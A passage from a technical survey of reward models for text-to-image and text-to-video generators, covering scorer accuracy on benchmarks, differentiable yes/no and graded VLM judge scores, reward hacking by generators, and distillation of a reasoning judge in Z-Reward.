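The difficulty of the pairs doesn't explain the reversal well either. Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which general judges agreed with one another, and the judges had probably been right about most of those. This should have lowered the judges' accuracy at least as much as the scorers'. Pairs from a single generator are harder, but judges also struggle with them. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of these pairs, compared with 79.7% of pairs from two different generators. Hu and colleagues don't report this comparison for the scorers.

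The difference in the scorers' results between the two benchmarks could still come from the images or the task. GenAI-Bench's images come from generators of 2024 or earlier and are closer to the scorers' training data. Its voters could choose on any grounds, much as Pick-a-Pic's users did, whereas the newer benchmark's annotators had to check faithfulness and rendered text first. Many of the newer benchmark's prompts also depend on reasoning or spatial relations, which the older scorers already handled poorly. Separating the effect of the images' age from that of the task would require old and new images for the same prompts, judged under the same instructions, which neither benchmark has.

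*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predicted overall preference better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but not as well as GPT-4o. Comparing the scorers with small or old vision-language judges can therefore make the scorers look strong.

Small models can do well on the newer images if they have a recent backbone and suitable training. RubricRM, a judge with nine billion parameters, first writes criteria for the prompt and then grades both images by them. After training on 31,835 pairs, some of which compared images from recent generators, it reached 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from about 66% for its untuned backbone. *RationalRewards* (2026) and *Think Before You Score* (2026) also report that judges with eight or nine billion parameters beat the trained scorers on this benchmark by reasoning in text first. Gradients cannot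 pass through that text, so none of these judges can directly replace a differentiable scorer.

### Differences by criterion

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between criteria. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, built pairs in which one image is better for a known reason:

- For *match to the prompt*, they selected pairs from existing datasets that differ in objects, attributes, actions, positions or counts.
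- For *safety*, they deleted the most toxic words from a prompt and generated images from both versions, or painted over the explicit parts of an image.
- For *visual defects*, they distorted a hand, face or other region of a good image, or blurred the image.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, leaving out pairs that a model called a tie.

| Model | Match to prompt | Safety | Visual defects |
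|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 |
| PickScore | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 |
| ImageReward | 64.7 | 38.7 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 (open) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 65.1 |

The scorers matched the best proprietary judges of the time at judging how well an image fits its prompt, and they beat most open VLMs at judging defects. They did worse than chance on safety. This may be because the safe image omits something the original prompt asked for, so a scorer that rewards a close match gives the unsafe image a higher score.

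GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 35.3% when Chen and colleagues counted ties as errors. This means it never preferred the unsafe image but called about two-thirds of the pairs ties. By the same calculation, PickScore chose the unsafe image in about half of all pairs.

These strengths and weaknesses carried over to trained generators. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferences of six models, including HPSv2.1, and asked people to rank the results from 1 (best) to 6. The generator trained on HPSv2.1's preferences had the best average rank for match to the prompt, 2.35, and the worst for safety, 2.39, compared with 1.64 for safety for the generator trained on Gemini Ultra's preferences.

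Scorers have an advantage on any criterion because they rate images one at a time, so the order of the images can't affect the result. When Chen and colleagues showed InternVL-Chat the worse image first, its accuracy in judging match to the prompt fell from 75.8% to 34.8%.

MJ-Bench provides little evidence about how scorers fare on images from current generators. Its images come from Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, and its artificial defects are now easy to spot. HPSv3 gets 97.6% of the image pairs with these defects right.

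### When added detail lowers the score

Strong generators usually include every object the prompt mentions, which early ones often failed to do, so people choose between their images by lighting, texture and background detail that the prompt never specified. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP penalize this extra detail.

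They divide the information in an image $v$ into a part shared with the text $t$ and a remainder that the text doesn't cover, $I(v)=I(v;t)+I(v|t)$. They then approximate CLIP similarity as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A poor image that captures 6 of them and adds 4 of its own scores $6/\sqrt{10\times10}=0.60$. A better one that captures 9 and adds 6 scores 0.73. A rich image that captures all 10 and adds 15 scores only 0.63. Training on such a scorer would help a weak generator, which still has to learn to follow the prompt, but would push a strong one towards plainer images. Ba and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation and don't derive it from how CLIP is trained, so the argument depends on their experiments.

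When a language model added detail to the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the images' average CLIP similarity fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and their average ImageReward score fell from 0.955 to 0.914, while their average PickScore hardly changed, from 22.03 to 22.01. In a separate test, 75% of the time PickScore gave the image from the detailed prompt a higher score than the image that Pick-a-Pic's users had preferred. ImageReward did so 58% of the time and CLIP 53%.

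Ba and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is a version of CLIP retrained to measure only whether the image contains what the text describes. Its training target is the CLIP similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1, so detail beyond a full match does not lower the score. Images from detailed prompts always get the full score of 1. The second part, called HP, takes only the image as input and learns to rank the image from the detailed prompt first, the preferred Pick-a-Pic image second, and the rejected one last. The team made 360,000 detailed images for this training.

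The product of the two scores had an average accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 79.0% for PickScore. But all of that gain comes from pairs that include one of the new images, which the team had defined as the best. The product was right on 100% of these pairs, which suggests that it may simply be recognizing images from newer generators. On the pairs that people had judged, it was right 66.4% of the time and PickScore 74.8%.

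The results for trained generators are better evidence. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the gradients of several scorers and measured how well it followed GenEval's prompts. Accuracy was 69% before training. It fell to 66% with PickScore and 13% with plain CLIP, stayed at 69% with HPSv2, and rose to 70% with ImageReward and 71% with the capped score. In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, the generator trained on HP beat the untrained one 70.9% of the time and the PickScore-trained one 61.7% of the time.

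The damage from PickScore doesn't fit the proposed explanation, however. Training on PickScore distorted colors and style, but it also added detail and gave the highest aesthetic score of all the runs, so it apparently didn't harm this generator by making its images too plain.

### Stronger generators and repeated training

*HPSv3++* distinguishes two ways in which images move away from a scorer's training data. This happens when a stronger generator is released, and also when a generator is trained to raise its scores. Each training update makes high-scoring images more common and the images for a prompt more alike. The scorer then has to compare near-duplicates from one generator, whereas annotators often compared clearly different images from several. During one such training run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

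To deal with stronger generators, HPSv3++ collected about 185,000 prompts and made six images for each with Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's data. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they matched the prompt and once for aesthetics. Filtering left 95,000 pairs for prompt match and 117,000 for aesthetics, 212,000 in all. Both images in a pair always come from the same generator.

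The first training stage adds the new preferences without erasing the old ones. At each step, the developers compute a gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ from the new pairs and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from HPSv3's original data. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

$$g=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

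The result is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a small step along it leaves the loss on that batch of old data almost unchanged.

The second stage addresses changes during training. The scorer now estimates the generator's strength from the images and takes the current training step as an extra input. It learns from labeled pairs and from unlabeled images made by four generators, some saved at different points in training. One loss term encourages a wider spread of scores among images for the same prompt, and another encourages that spread to increase more for stronger generators and later steps.

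| Scorer | HPD v3 | New pairs, aesthetics | New pairs, match to prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 with a newer backbone | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After stage one | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After stage two | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Accuracy also rose on GenAI-Bench, from 70.8% for HPSv3 to 76.3%, but fell on ImageReward's older test, from 66.8% to 66.0%. HPSv3's results on the new pairs probably overstate its accuracy, because the developers discarded any pair on which both HPSv3 and a VLM disagreed with the annotator.

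The large gain from stage two is hard to explain. Its only human labels concerned aesthetics, yet accuracy in judging how well images match the prompt rose by 8.3 points. A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since doubling every score would double the spread without changing any rankings. Doubling the scores would also hardly affect training with Flow-GRPO, the policy-gradient method used in these experiments, because it normally divides score differences by their spread.

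Twelve annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image that were trained identically except for the scorer, and they preferred the HPSv3++ version to the HPSv3 version in 77.5% of comparisons over 100 prompts. With FLUX.1-dev, training with HPSv3 raised GenEval accuracy from 87.0% to 89.3% by step 200, but accuracy fell to 82.5% by step 500. With HPSv3++, it peaked at 90.8% and ended at 90.3%. With Stable Diffusion XL, accuracy fell below its starting point under both scorers, though less with HPSv3++. The developers acknowledge that generators can still exploit HPSv3++ and that its visible advantage over HPSv3 shrinks under gentler training settings.

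### What an accuracy figure is worth a year later

HPSv3 was 76.9% accurate on its own test, but only four months later the same scorer was 60.2% accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Its margin over chance fell from 27 points to 10. The 76.9% applies to the generators, prompts and annotator instructions used in the first test, and a developer with a newer generator can't assume that it still holds.

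The ranking of scorers may last longer than their accuracy. HPSv3, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward rank in the same order on HPD v3 and Multimodal RewardBench 2. But PickScore ranks last of the four on ImageReward's 2023 test, and rankings also depend on the generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that when Su and colleagues used scorers to select images from four generators, some existing scorers were among the best with one generator and in the middle with another.

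A scorer trained on recent data can still become unreliable when a generator is trained against it. The Arena scorer described in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* was trained on votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026. When its developers trained FLUX.2-dev on that scorer alone, the score kept rising while image quality soon leveled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore, whose data were three years older. Developers can refit the scorer while the generator trains, as LaSRO and TDM-R1 do. An easier option is to check the scorer against people's choices on a few hundred pairs of the current generator's images. With 400 pairs, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 77%.

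## Using a vision-language judge's answer probabilities as the score

Preference training teaches a VLM about people's taste but can weaken its ability to check an image against a prompt. A developer can avoid that loss by using the VLM unchanged as the scorer. The developer shows it the image, asks a question such as "Does this image match the prompt?", and computes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it samples one.

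For every word in its vocabulary, a VLM computes a number called a logit. The probability of each word is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If only "Yes" and "No" count as answers, the probability of "Yes" is

$$r=\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}).$$

The network computes both logits from the pixels in a single forward pass, without drawing any words. Backpropagation then gives the reward gradient for an image $y$:

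$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}=r(1-r)\left(\frac{\partial z_{\text{Yes}}}{\partial y}-\frac{\partial z_{\text{No}}}{\partial y}\right).$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". The score is then σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If a slight change to the image raises the "Yes" logit by 0.1 and lowers the "No" logit by 0.1, the score rises to σ(1.7) ≈ 0.85.

### Why sampled reasoning breaks the gradient

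For a judge that reasons in writing first, such as RationalRewards, let $w$ be the reasoning, which the judge draws with probability $p(w\mid y)$, and let $r(y,w)$ be the probability of "Yes" after that text. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_y\,\mathbb{E}_w[r(y,w)]=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_y r(y,w)+r(y,w)\,\nabla_y\log p(w\mid y)\big].$$

Backpropagating from the final answer gives only the first term. The second term describes how changing the image would change the reasoning, and estimating it takes many samples, as in policy-gradient training.

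The first term may also be close to zero. If the judge has just written that a clock reads 10:10, it will probably answer no when asked whether the clock shows 4:45, regardless of any small changes the generator makes to the pixels. The image then affects the answer mostly through the sampled words.

### VQAScore and the benefit of newer models

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced VQAScore, an early version of this score, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* to measure how well an image fits its prompt. They ask a vision-language model "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." and use the probability of "Yes" among all possible next words as the score.

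One test of VQAScore is a strict version of Winoground, in which a scorer must match two similar captions to two images in both directions. Guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time and people succeed 85.5%. ImageReward scored 12.8%, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%. In *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026), VQAScore reached 75.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer VLM.

A major attraction of the approach is that researchers can switch to a newer VLM without collecting preferences or retraining a scorer. Ramos and colleagues compared scores with people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the scorer and the people ranked the images identically. GenAI-Bench here is Lin and colleagues' set of prompts and ratings, not the voting dataset of the same name.

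| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageReward | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| PickScore | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| DynEval-4B, a trained evaluator | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| VQAScore with its original 2024 model | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |

DynEval-4B is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, and the fine-tuning helped on TIFA160 but not on the other two datasets. These ratings measure only how well an image matches its prompt. Su and colleagues found on ImageReward's test that an untuned VLM is much worse at predicting which image people prefer overall.

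A single question about a long prompt can also miss small errors. Splitting the prompt into several questions helps with details but can mishandle negation. For "a kitchen without a table", a program might ask "Is there a table?" and reward "Yes", which penalizes a correct image. On a test of negated captions, this kind of scoring with Qwen3.5-27B was right only 19.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for one question about the whole caption.

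Ramos and colleagues solve this by having the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone. If the probabilities of "Yes" are $p_v$ and $p_t$, and "No" takes the remaining probability, the score is the chance that the two answers agree:

$$a=p_vp_t+(1-p_v)(1-p_t).$$

Accuracy on negated captions rose to 88.3%. Ramos and colleagues use the formula only for evaluation, but it would also suit gradient training. Its derivative with respect to $p_v$ is $2p_t-1$, which is negative when the caption implies "No", so following the gradient would remove the table instead of adding one.

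### Confidence and image quality

The probability of "Yes" may not be calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 may not be correct 90% of the time. Even a calibrated probability would only measure the chance that an image passes the test, not how good the image is. Two images that plainly show a red cube could both score close to 1, even if one is much better lit. Z-Reward keeps more information about quality by using the probabilities of several grades.

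The gradient also shrinks as the judge becomes more confident. The factor $r(1-r)$ is 0.149 in the example above, but 0.0025 when the two logits differ by 6, about 60 times smaller. An image that the judge confidently rejects therefore contributes little to training, although it may need the most improvement.

Maximizing $\log r$ helps with images the judge confidently rejects, because it scales the gradient of the logit difference by $1-r$, which is close to 1 for confident rejections and close to 0 for confident approvals. A developer could also maximize the logit difference directly, which removes this scaling. But training would then push equally hard to raise the scores of images that already pass, which could encourage the generator to exploit the judge.

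### Training a video generator with a frozen judge

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) applies the idea to video, training Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, with an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge is asked whether the video matches the prompt, and training maximizes the log-probability of the desired answer. The gradient passes through the judge, the decoder and the last few denoising steps.

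The full version uses separate questions about the match to the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. For physics and quality, the VLM also sees a real video with the same caption as a reference. Each question has a stored answer and a short explanation, which Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote before training. The generator is trained to make this stored text probable when the VLM sees the generated video, using the loss

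$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,t}\log p\big(w_{i,t}\mid \text{video},\,q_i,\,w_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is word $t$ of the stored response to question $q_i$ and $M$ is the total number of words. For the questions that use a real video, the probability also depends on that video.

The words of the response are fixed, so the loss is differentiable even though they include an explanation. But the VLM does not reason anew about each generated video. The developers acknowledge that a correct video can lose points if it would need different wording.

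On the benchmark VBench-2.0, the overall score rose from 52.99 to 55.38, and three runs with different random seeds averaged 55.44. Training with VideoAlign, a scorer fitted to human preferences for videos, raised the score to 53.55, while training with PickScore lowered it to 49.62. The single-question version reached 53.70. The developers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmark, which probably inflates all these results a little.

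Sixteen annotators also compared videos from the trained and original generators, with three pairs for each of 200 prompts. Judging only how well the videos followed the prompt, they preferred the trained generator 29% of the time and the original 17%, with ties in 54%. The study did not include the generators trained on other scorers.

The gain depended on combining the explanations with real reference videos. The table gives VBench-2.0 scores for training on the same questions with and without each.

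| Stored response | Without real videos | With matching real videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers only | 53.02 | 53.30 |
| Answers and explanations | 53.15 | 55.38 |

Without the real videos, neither result differs measurably from the original generator's 52.99. The same pattern appeared with a second collection of 5,000 videos. Fine-tuning directly on the real videos gave only 53.42, so imitating them does not alone explain the method's improvement. The method needs no preference labels, but it needs a captioned real video for every training prompt.

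### Where the gradient falls and how training fails

The developers also added blur, noise or frozen frames to parts of 200 videos and measured how much of the gradient fell on the damaged regions. These regions made up about 10% of the video but received 25% of the gradient's total magnitude, 2.5 times their share. When the loss used only the answers, without the explanations, they received 1.3 times their share. This suggests that the explanations help to locate defects, although a large gradient in the right place may still point towards a bad repair.

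Scores from questions about whether a video matched its prompt responded little to defects in parts of the scene that the prompt didn't mention. On videos whose captions didn't describe the background, damaged foreground objects received 2.34 times their share of the gradient, while damaged backgrounds received 1.05 times theirs. A generator trained only on such questions therefore gets little correction for errors in the background.

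Training on only one of the three groups of questions left the overall score below the original generator's. With only the physics questions, the physics score rose from 48.40 to 56.28, while the creativity score fell from 53.79 to 37.04. The developers interpret this as the generator exploiting a narrow objective.

Combining all three groups delayed the problem, but the full method still collapsed after about 3,000 training steps. Longer explanations made it collapse sooner, with the score falling from 54.85 at step 2,000 to 51.89 at step 3,000.

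### The cost of backpropagating through the judge

Training used 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The full method needed 75 GB per GPU, even with only one video on each. To fit in memory, it used a lighter decoder, recomputed intermediate values during the backward pass, and showed the judge only 10 of the video's 49 frames.

Backpropagating through the last four denoising steps gave the score of 55.38. Using only the last step reduced memory use to 56 GB but lowered the score to 53.16. Showing the judge only two frames saved 13 GB, but the score fell to 50.83, well below the original generator's.

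VideoAlign needed 72 GB of memory, almost as much as *Diffusion-DRF*, and each step took about the same time, so high memory use is not specific to yes/no scores. But *Diffusion-DRF* improved for longer and reached its best checkpoint after 158 GPU-hours, compared with 50 for VideoAlign.

### Training the judge but keeping its answer format

Other developers fine-tune the VLM but still use its answer probabilities instead of adding a scoring head. Su and colleagues found that this preserved more visual understanding but slightly reduced preference accuracy.

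Li, Fang and colleagues (*WorldModelBench*, 2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter VLM on 67,000 human labels about whether videos follow instructions, obey physical laws and look coherent. To train the video generator OpenSora, they optimized the difference between the VLM's probabilities of "Yes" and "No", summed over the criteria. If the two probabilities sum to 1, their difference is $2r-1$, which saturates as $r$ does. They showed sample videos with less flicker and better instruction following but reported no measurements of the improvement.

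*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides much more evidence about judge size. The ByteDance team trained VLMs with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images made from the same prompt. The judge answers whether the second image is better, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. When the judge is used to train the generator, the first image is a strong example selected from several candidates, and the second is the image being scored.

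A larger VLM wrote the reasons in the judge's training data. The answer comes before the reasons in some examples and after them in others. During generator training, Wu and colleagues use the answer-first format, so they can get the probability in one forward pass and apply ReFL. The judge may have learned from the reasons, but it scores each new image without writing any first.

The table shows how judge size affected two generators. Human evaluators checked whether the images contained the elements requested in 240 prompts; higher scores are better. The accuracy column uses preference pairs from ImageReward's data and HPS.

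| Judge size | Preference accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training on a judge | — | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Seedream gained nearly ten points when the judge grew from 1B to 26B, while FLUX gained less than three. A judge's accuracy only partly predicts these results. The 4B and 8B judges were equally accurate on this test, but the 8B judge improved Seedream more. On pairs held out from the judges' training data, the 4B judge was less accurate than the 2B judge (65.4% against 69.4%), yet it improved Seedream far more.

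The answer format mattered less than the judge's size. With an 8B judge that scored one image at a time, replacing a scoring head with the probability of "Yes" raised FLUX's result from 70.8 to 71.6 and Seedream's from 80.7 to 81.0. Showing the judge the comparison image as well raised them to 73.0 and 81.6. In a separate test, training the judge on written reasons raised Seedream's result from 81.6 to 83.6.

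### RewardDance's evidence against reward hacking

Wu and colleagues say their large judges resist reward hacking, citing scores that continue to vary late in training. Small judges' scores settle into a narrow range, which the researchers interpret as the generator collapsing into similar images that all score highly.

Variation in the scores is only indirect evidence of variety in the images. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.95 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.22, and at an average of 0.99 the limit is 0.10. The spread must therefore shrink as more images get scores close to 1, even if the images remain diverse. A stricter judge could keep the spread wide by giving fewer high scores.

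The rising human ratings are better evidence, because they show that the generator did more than raise the judge's score. But raters assessed only whether the images contained the requested elements, so their ratings would not reveal harsh colors or repetitive styles, which are common signs of reward hacking. A more direct test would measure people's overall preferences and the variety of the images throughout a long training run.

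### Steering the sampler with a VLM

The gradient can also improve a single image without changing the generator's weights. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) uses $\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})$ as the score and adds its gradient to the sampler's update at each step. A VLM can't usefully judge a mostly noisy image, so the method first predicts the finished image and scores that.

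A denoiser's usual one-step prediction is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a clock's hands could still point in several directions, they look blurred in the average. A flow map gives a sharper prediction because it learns to map a noisy image directly to the endpoint of its sampling path. If $X_t(x_t)$ is this prediction at time $t$, where $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished image), the added gradient is proportional to $t\,\nabla_{x_t}r(X_t(x_t))$.

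Sabour and colleagues built a flow map from FLUX.1-dev and tested it on 600 prompts from UniGenBench++, a benchmark scored by another VLM. The table gives the average percentage of criteria met and the number of network evaluations per set of four images.

| Method | Criteria met | Evaluations |
|---|---:|---:|
| FLUX.1-dev without selection | 61.8% | 180 |
| Best-of-256 selection | 73.8% | 11,520 |
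| Gradient at blurry one-step predictions | 72.9% | 11,520 |
| Gradient with a one-step flow map | 74.9% | 3,840 |
| Gradient with a two-step flow map | 75.6% | 6,720 |

When predictions were blurry, using the gradient did no better than selecting finished images by their scores. This fits Xu and colleagues' decision to restrict ReFL to late denoising steps. When predictions were sharper, the gradient beat selection, but by at most about two percentage points. The evaluation counts match the generator's steps in the selection runs, so they seem to leave out the compute needed to run the judge and backpropagate through it.

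Switching to a different generator helped more. Best-of-256 selection with FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX, reached 77.4% with 1,024 evaluations and no gradients. Sabour and colleagues argue that gradients still help with unusual requests that the generator would rarely satisfy by chance.

One such request was for a clock showing exactly 4:45. When the VLM question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", the search raised the score by writing "4:45" on the clock face. More detailed questions closed some of these loopholes but became unreliable with four or more conditions. Adding the scores from three simpler questions worked better: whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12.

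## Z-Reward and the distillation of a reasoning judge

A judge that reasons in writing can check an image against the prompt item by item, but it generates hundreds of words for each image, and the sampled words block the reward gradient. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, June 2026), from a team at Alibaba, proposes using such a judge only to train a scorer that needs less compute. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter VLM, the teacher, to reason about an image and then grade it. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter VLM, the student, to give the teacher's grades without the reasoning, a kind of imitation called *distillation*. They evaluated both models on the same test, so the results show how much accuracy is lost by using the student.

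### What annotators can see and a scorer cannot

Annotators graded each image on four criteria: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Their guide describes grades 1 to 5 by the errors each one allows. For example, an image with one or two subtle defects gets a 4, and one with obvious errors in its main subject gets a 3. The guide has 15 to 20 example images for each grade on each criterion, and the team added difficult cases as the work went on.

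Annotators then compared images that had the same prompt and grade, and raised or lowered the grades by half a point if they could tell the images apart. The final labels run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Quality-control annotators reviewed the results, and the team kept only the work of annotators who did well enough in audits.

A scorer has neither of these aids. It receives one image and one prompt, so it cannot compare candidates. The examples would not fit in its input either. With 15 images per grade and 1,024 tokens per image, Jin and colleagues estimate that they would take up

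$$4 \text{ criteria} \times 5 \text{ grades} \times 15 \text{ images} \times 1{,}024 = 307{,}200 \text{ tokens},$$

before any written instructions. The scorer has to learn the guide's standards during training instead.

### A score from several grades

Z-Reward extends the yes/no score to several possible answers. It follows Q-Align, an earlier scorer of image quality. As *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024) explains, Q-Align takes the probabilities of the words "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", rescales them to sum to 1, and uses them to average the values 1 to 5. If $q(s)$ is the probability of grade $s$, the score is the mean

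$$\mu=\sum_s s\,q(s).$$

Probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 for grades 1 to 5 give a mean score of 4.04. The mean preserves differences that a written grade would hide, since scores of 3.8 and 4.2 could both appear as "4". When Jin and colleagues trained judges with rewards computed from the mean instead of the written grade, the judges became more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar advantage in judges of text, where the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

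The mean is also differentiable. If $z_s$ is the logit for grade $s$, its gradient for an image $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial y}=\sum_s q(s)\,(s-\mu)\,\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial y}.$$

The gradient is zero when one grade has all the probability. A yes/no score loses its gradient only at the two extremes, but a grading model that puts all its probability on a 3 also gives no gradient, even though the image could be much better. The scorer is more useful for training if it spreads some probability over neighboring grades.

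Written reasoning can reduce that spread. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before its grade, the average standard deviation of its grades on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. But across the models they tested, mean scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. These judges graded text without further training, so the result may not apply to Z-Reward's teacher.

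The spread of Z-Reward's grades reflects the model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between people, because Jin and colleagues usually had only one grade per training image. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) instead trains a scorer on the distribution of human scores for each image, which requires many annotators. Jin and colleagues tested how well the mean of Z-Reward's distribution matches people's grades, but not whether its spread matches the spread of people's grades.

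### Training the teacher

Each training example has two images for the same prompt, with human grades $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{s}'$ on one criterion. The teacher writes several pieces of reasoning about each image, and each piece leads to its own distribution and mean. Call the means for the first image $\mu_i$ and those for the second $\mu'_k$, with $G$ of each. A piece of reasoning about the first image earns the reward

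$$\lambda_1\left(1-\frac{|\mu_i-\hat{s}|}{4}\right)+\lambda_2\left(1-\frac{1}{4G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\big|(\mu_i-\mu'_k)-(\hat{s}-\hat{s}')\big|\right).$$

The first part is highest when the mean equals the human grade, and the second is highest when the difference between the two images equals the difference between their human grades. The 4 is the distance from the lowest grade to the highest, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two parts. The policy-gradient algorithm GRPO then makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely.

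With rewards alone, the teacher learns the grading scale slowly because it has to find good grades by trial and error. Jin and colleagues therefore add two directly differentiable losses. Minimizing the first, $-\log q_i(\hat{s})$, raises the probability of the human grade. The second is the error in the difference between the two means, averaged over all $G^2$ combinations of reasoning about the two images.

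They match differences in grades because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the order of the two images. If people gave the images 4.5 and 4.0, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.47 when the scores differ by 0.5, but only 0.02 when they differ by 4. Training would keep pushing the scores apart, towards 5 and 1, although both images are good. The loss on the difference is lowest when the scores differ by 0.5, as the grades do.

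This is a problem only when the same image wins every comparison. If many people compared the images and 62% preferred the first, the average Bradley–Terry loss would also be lowest at a difference of about 0.5. Two fixed grades contain no such disagreement, so nothing limits the difference. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, scores trained on grades can also be compared between prompts, because a 4 should represent the same quality for any prompt.

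### Training the student without the reasoning

To train the student, the teacher writes its reasoning $\rho$ and produces a distribution $q_T(s\mid\rho)$. The student sees only the prompt, the image and the criterion, and produces its own distribution $q_S(s)$. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_T\,\|\,q_S)=\sum_s q_T(s\mid\rho)\,\log\frac{q_T(s\mid\rho)}{q_S(s)}.$$

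Here is an invented example with five grades.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.04 |
| Student | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.60 |

The loss is about 0.10. Its derivative with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so a training step lowers the logits for grades 1 to 3 and raises those for 4 and 5. Ordinary training on a single human grade of 4 would also lower the logit for 5, because a single grade lacks the information in the teacher's distribution that a 5 would be more reasonable than a 3.

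The teacher may also grade the same image differently on different attempts. Suppose its reasoning mentions a sixth finger in half of its attempts, leading to a grade of 2, and omits the finger in the other half, leading to a 4. The student doesn't receive the reasoning, so it minimizes its average loss by giving each grade a probability of 0.5, for a score of 3. In general, the best possible student reproduces the teacher's grade distribution averaged over all the reasoning the teacher might write.

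Distillation helps with the gradient problem. Backpropagating from a reasoning judge's final answer misses the image's effect on the reasoning. The student learns the average grade as a direct function of the image, so its gradient can include that effect. But the loss compares only the grades of whole images, so a student can match those grades closely and still have the wrong gradient.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

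Jin and colleagues tested the models on held-out pairs of images that shared a prompt and had different average human grades. The table gives preference accuracy on all pairs and on pairs whose grades differed by more than half a point, as well as the correlation between each model's scores and the human grades.

| Model and training | Writes reasoning | All pairs | Clear pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
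| 27B, untuned | No | 74.4% | 95.4% | 0.63 |
| 27B, supervised | No | 81.4% | 96.4% | 0.65 |
| 27B, RewardDance | No | 84.3% | 97.1% | 0.67 |
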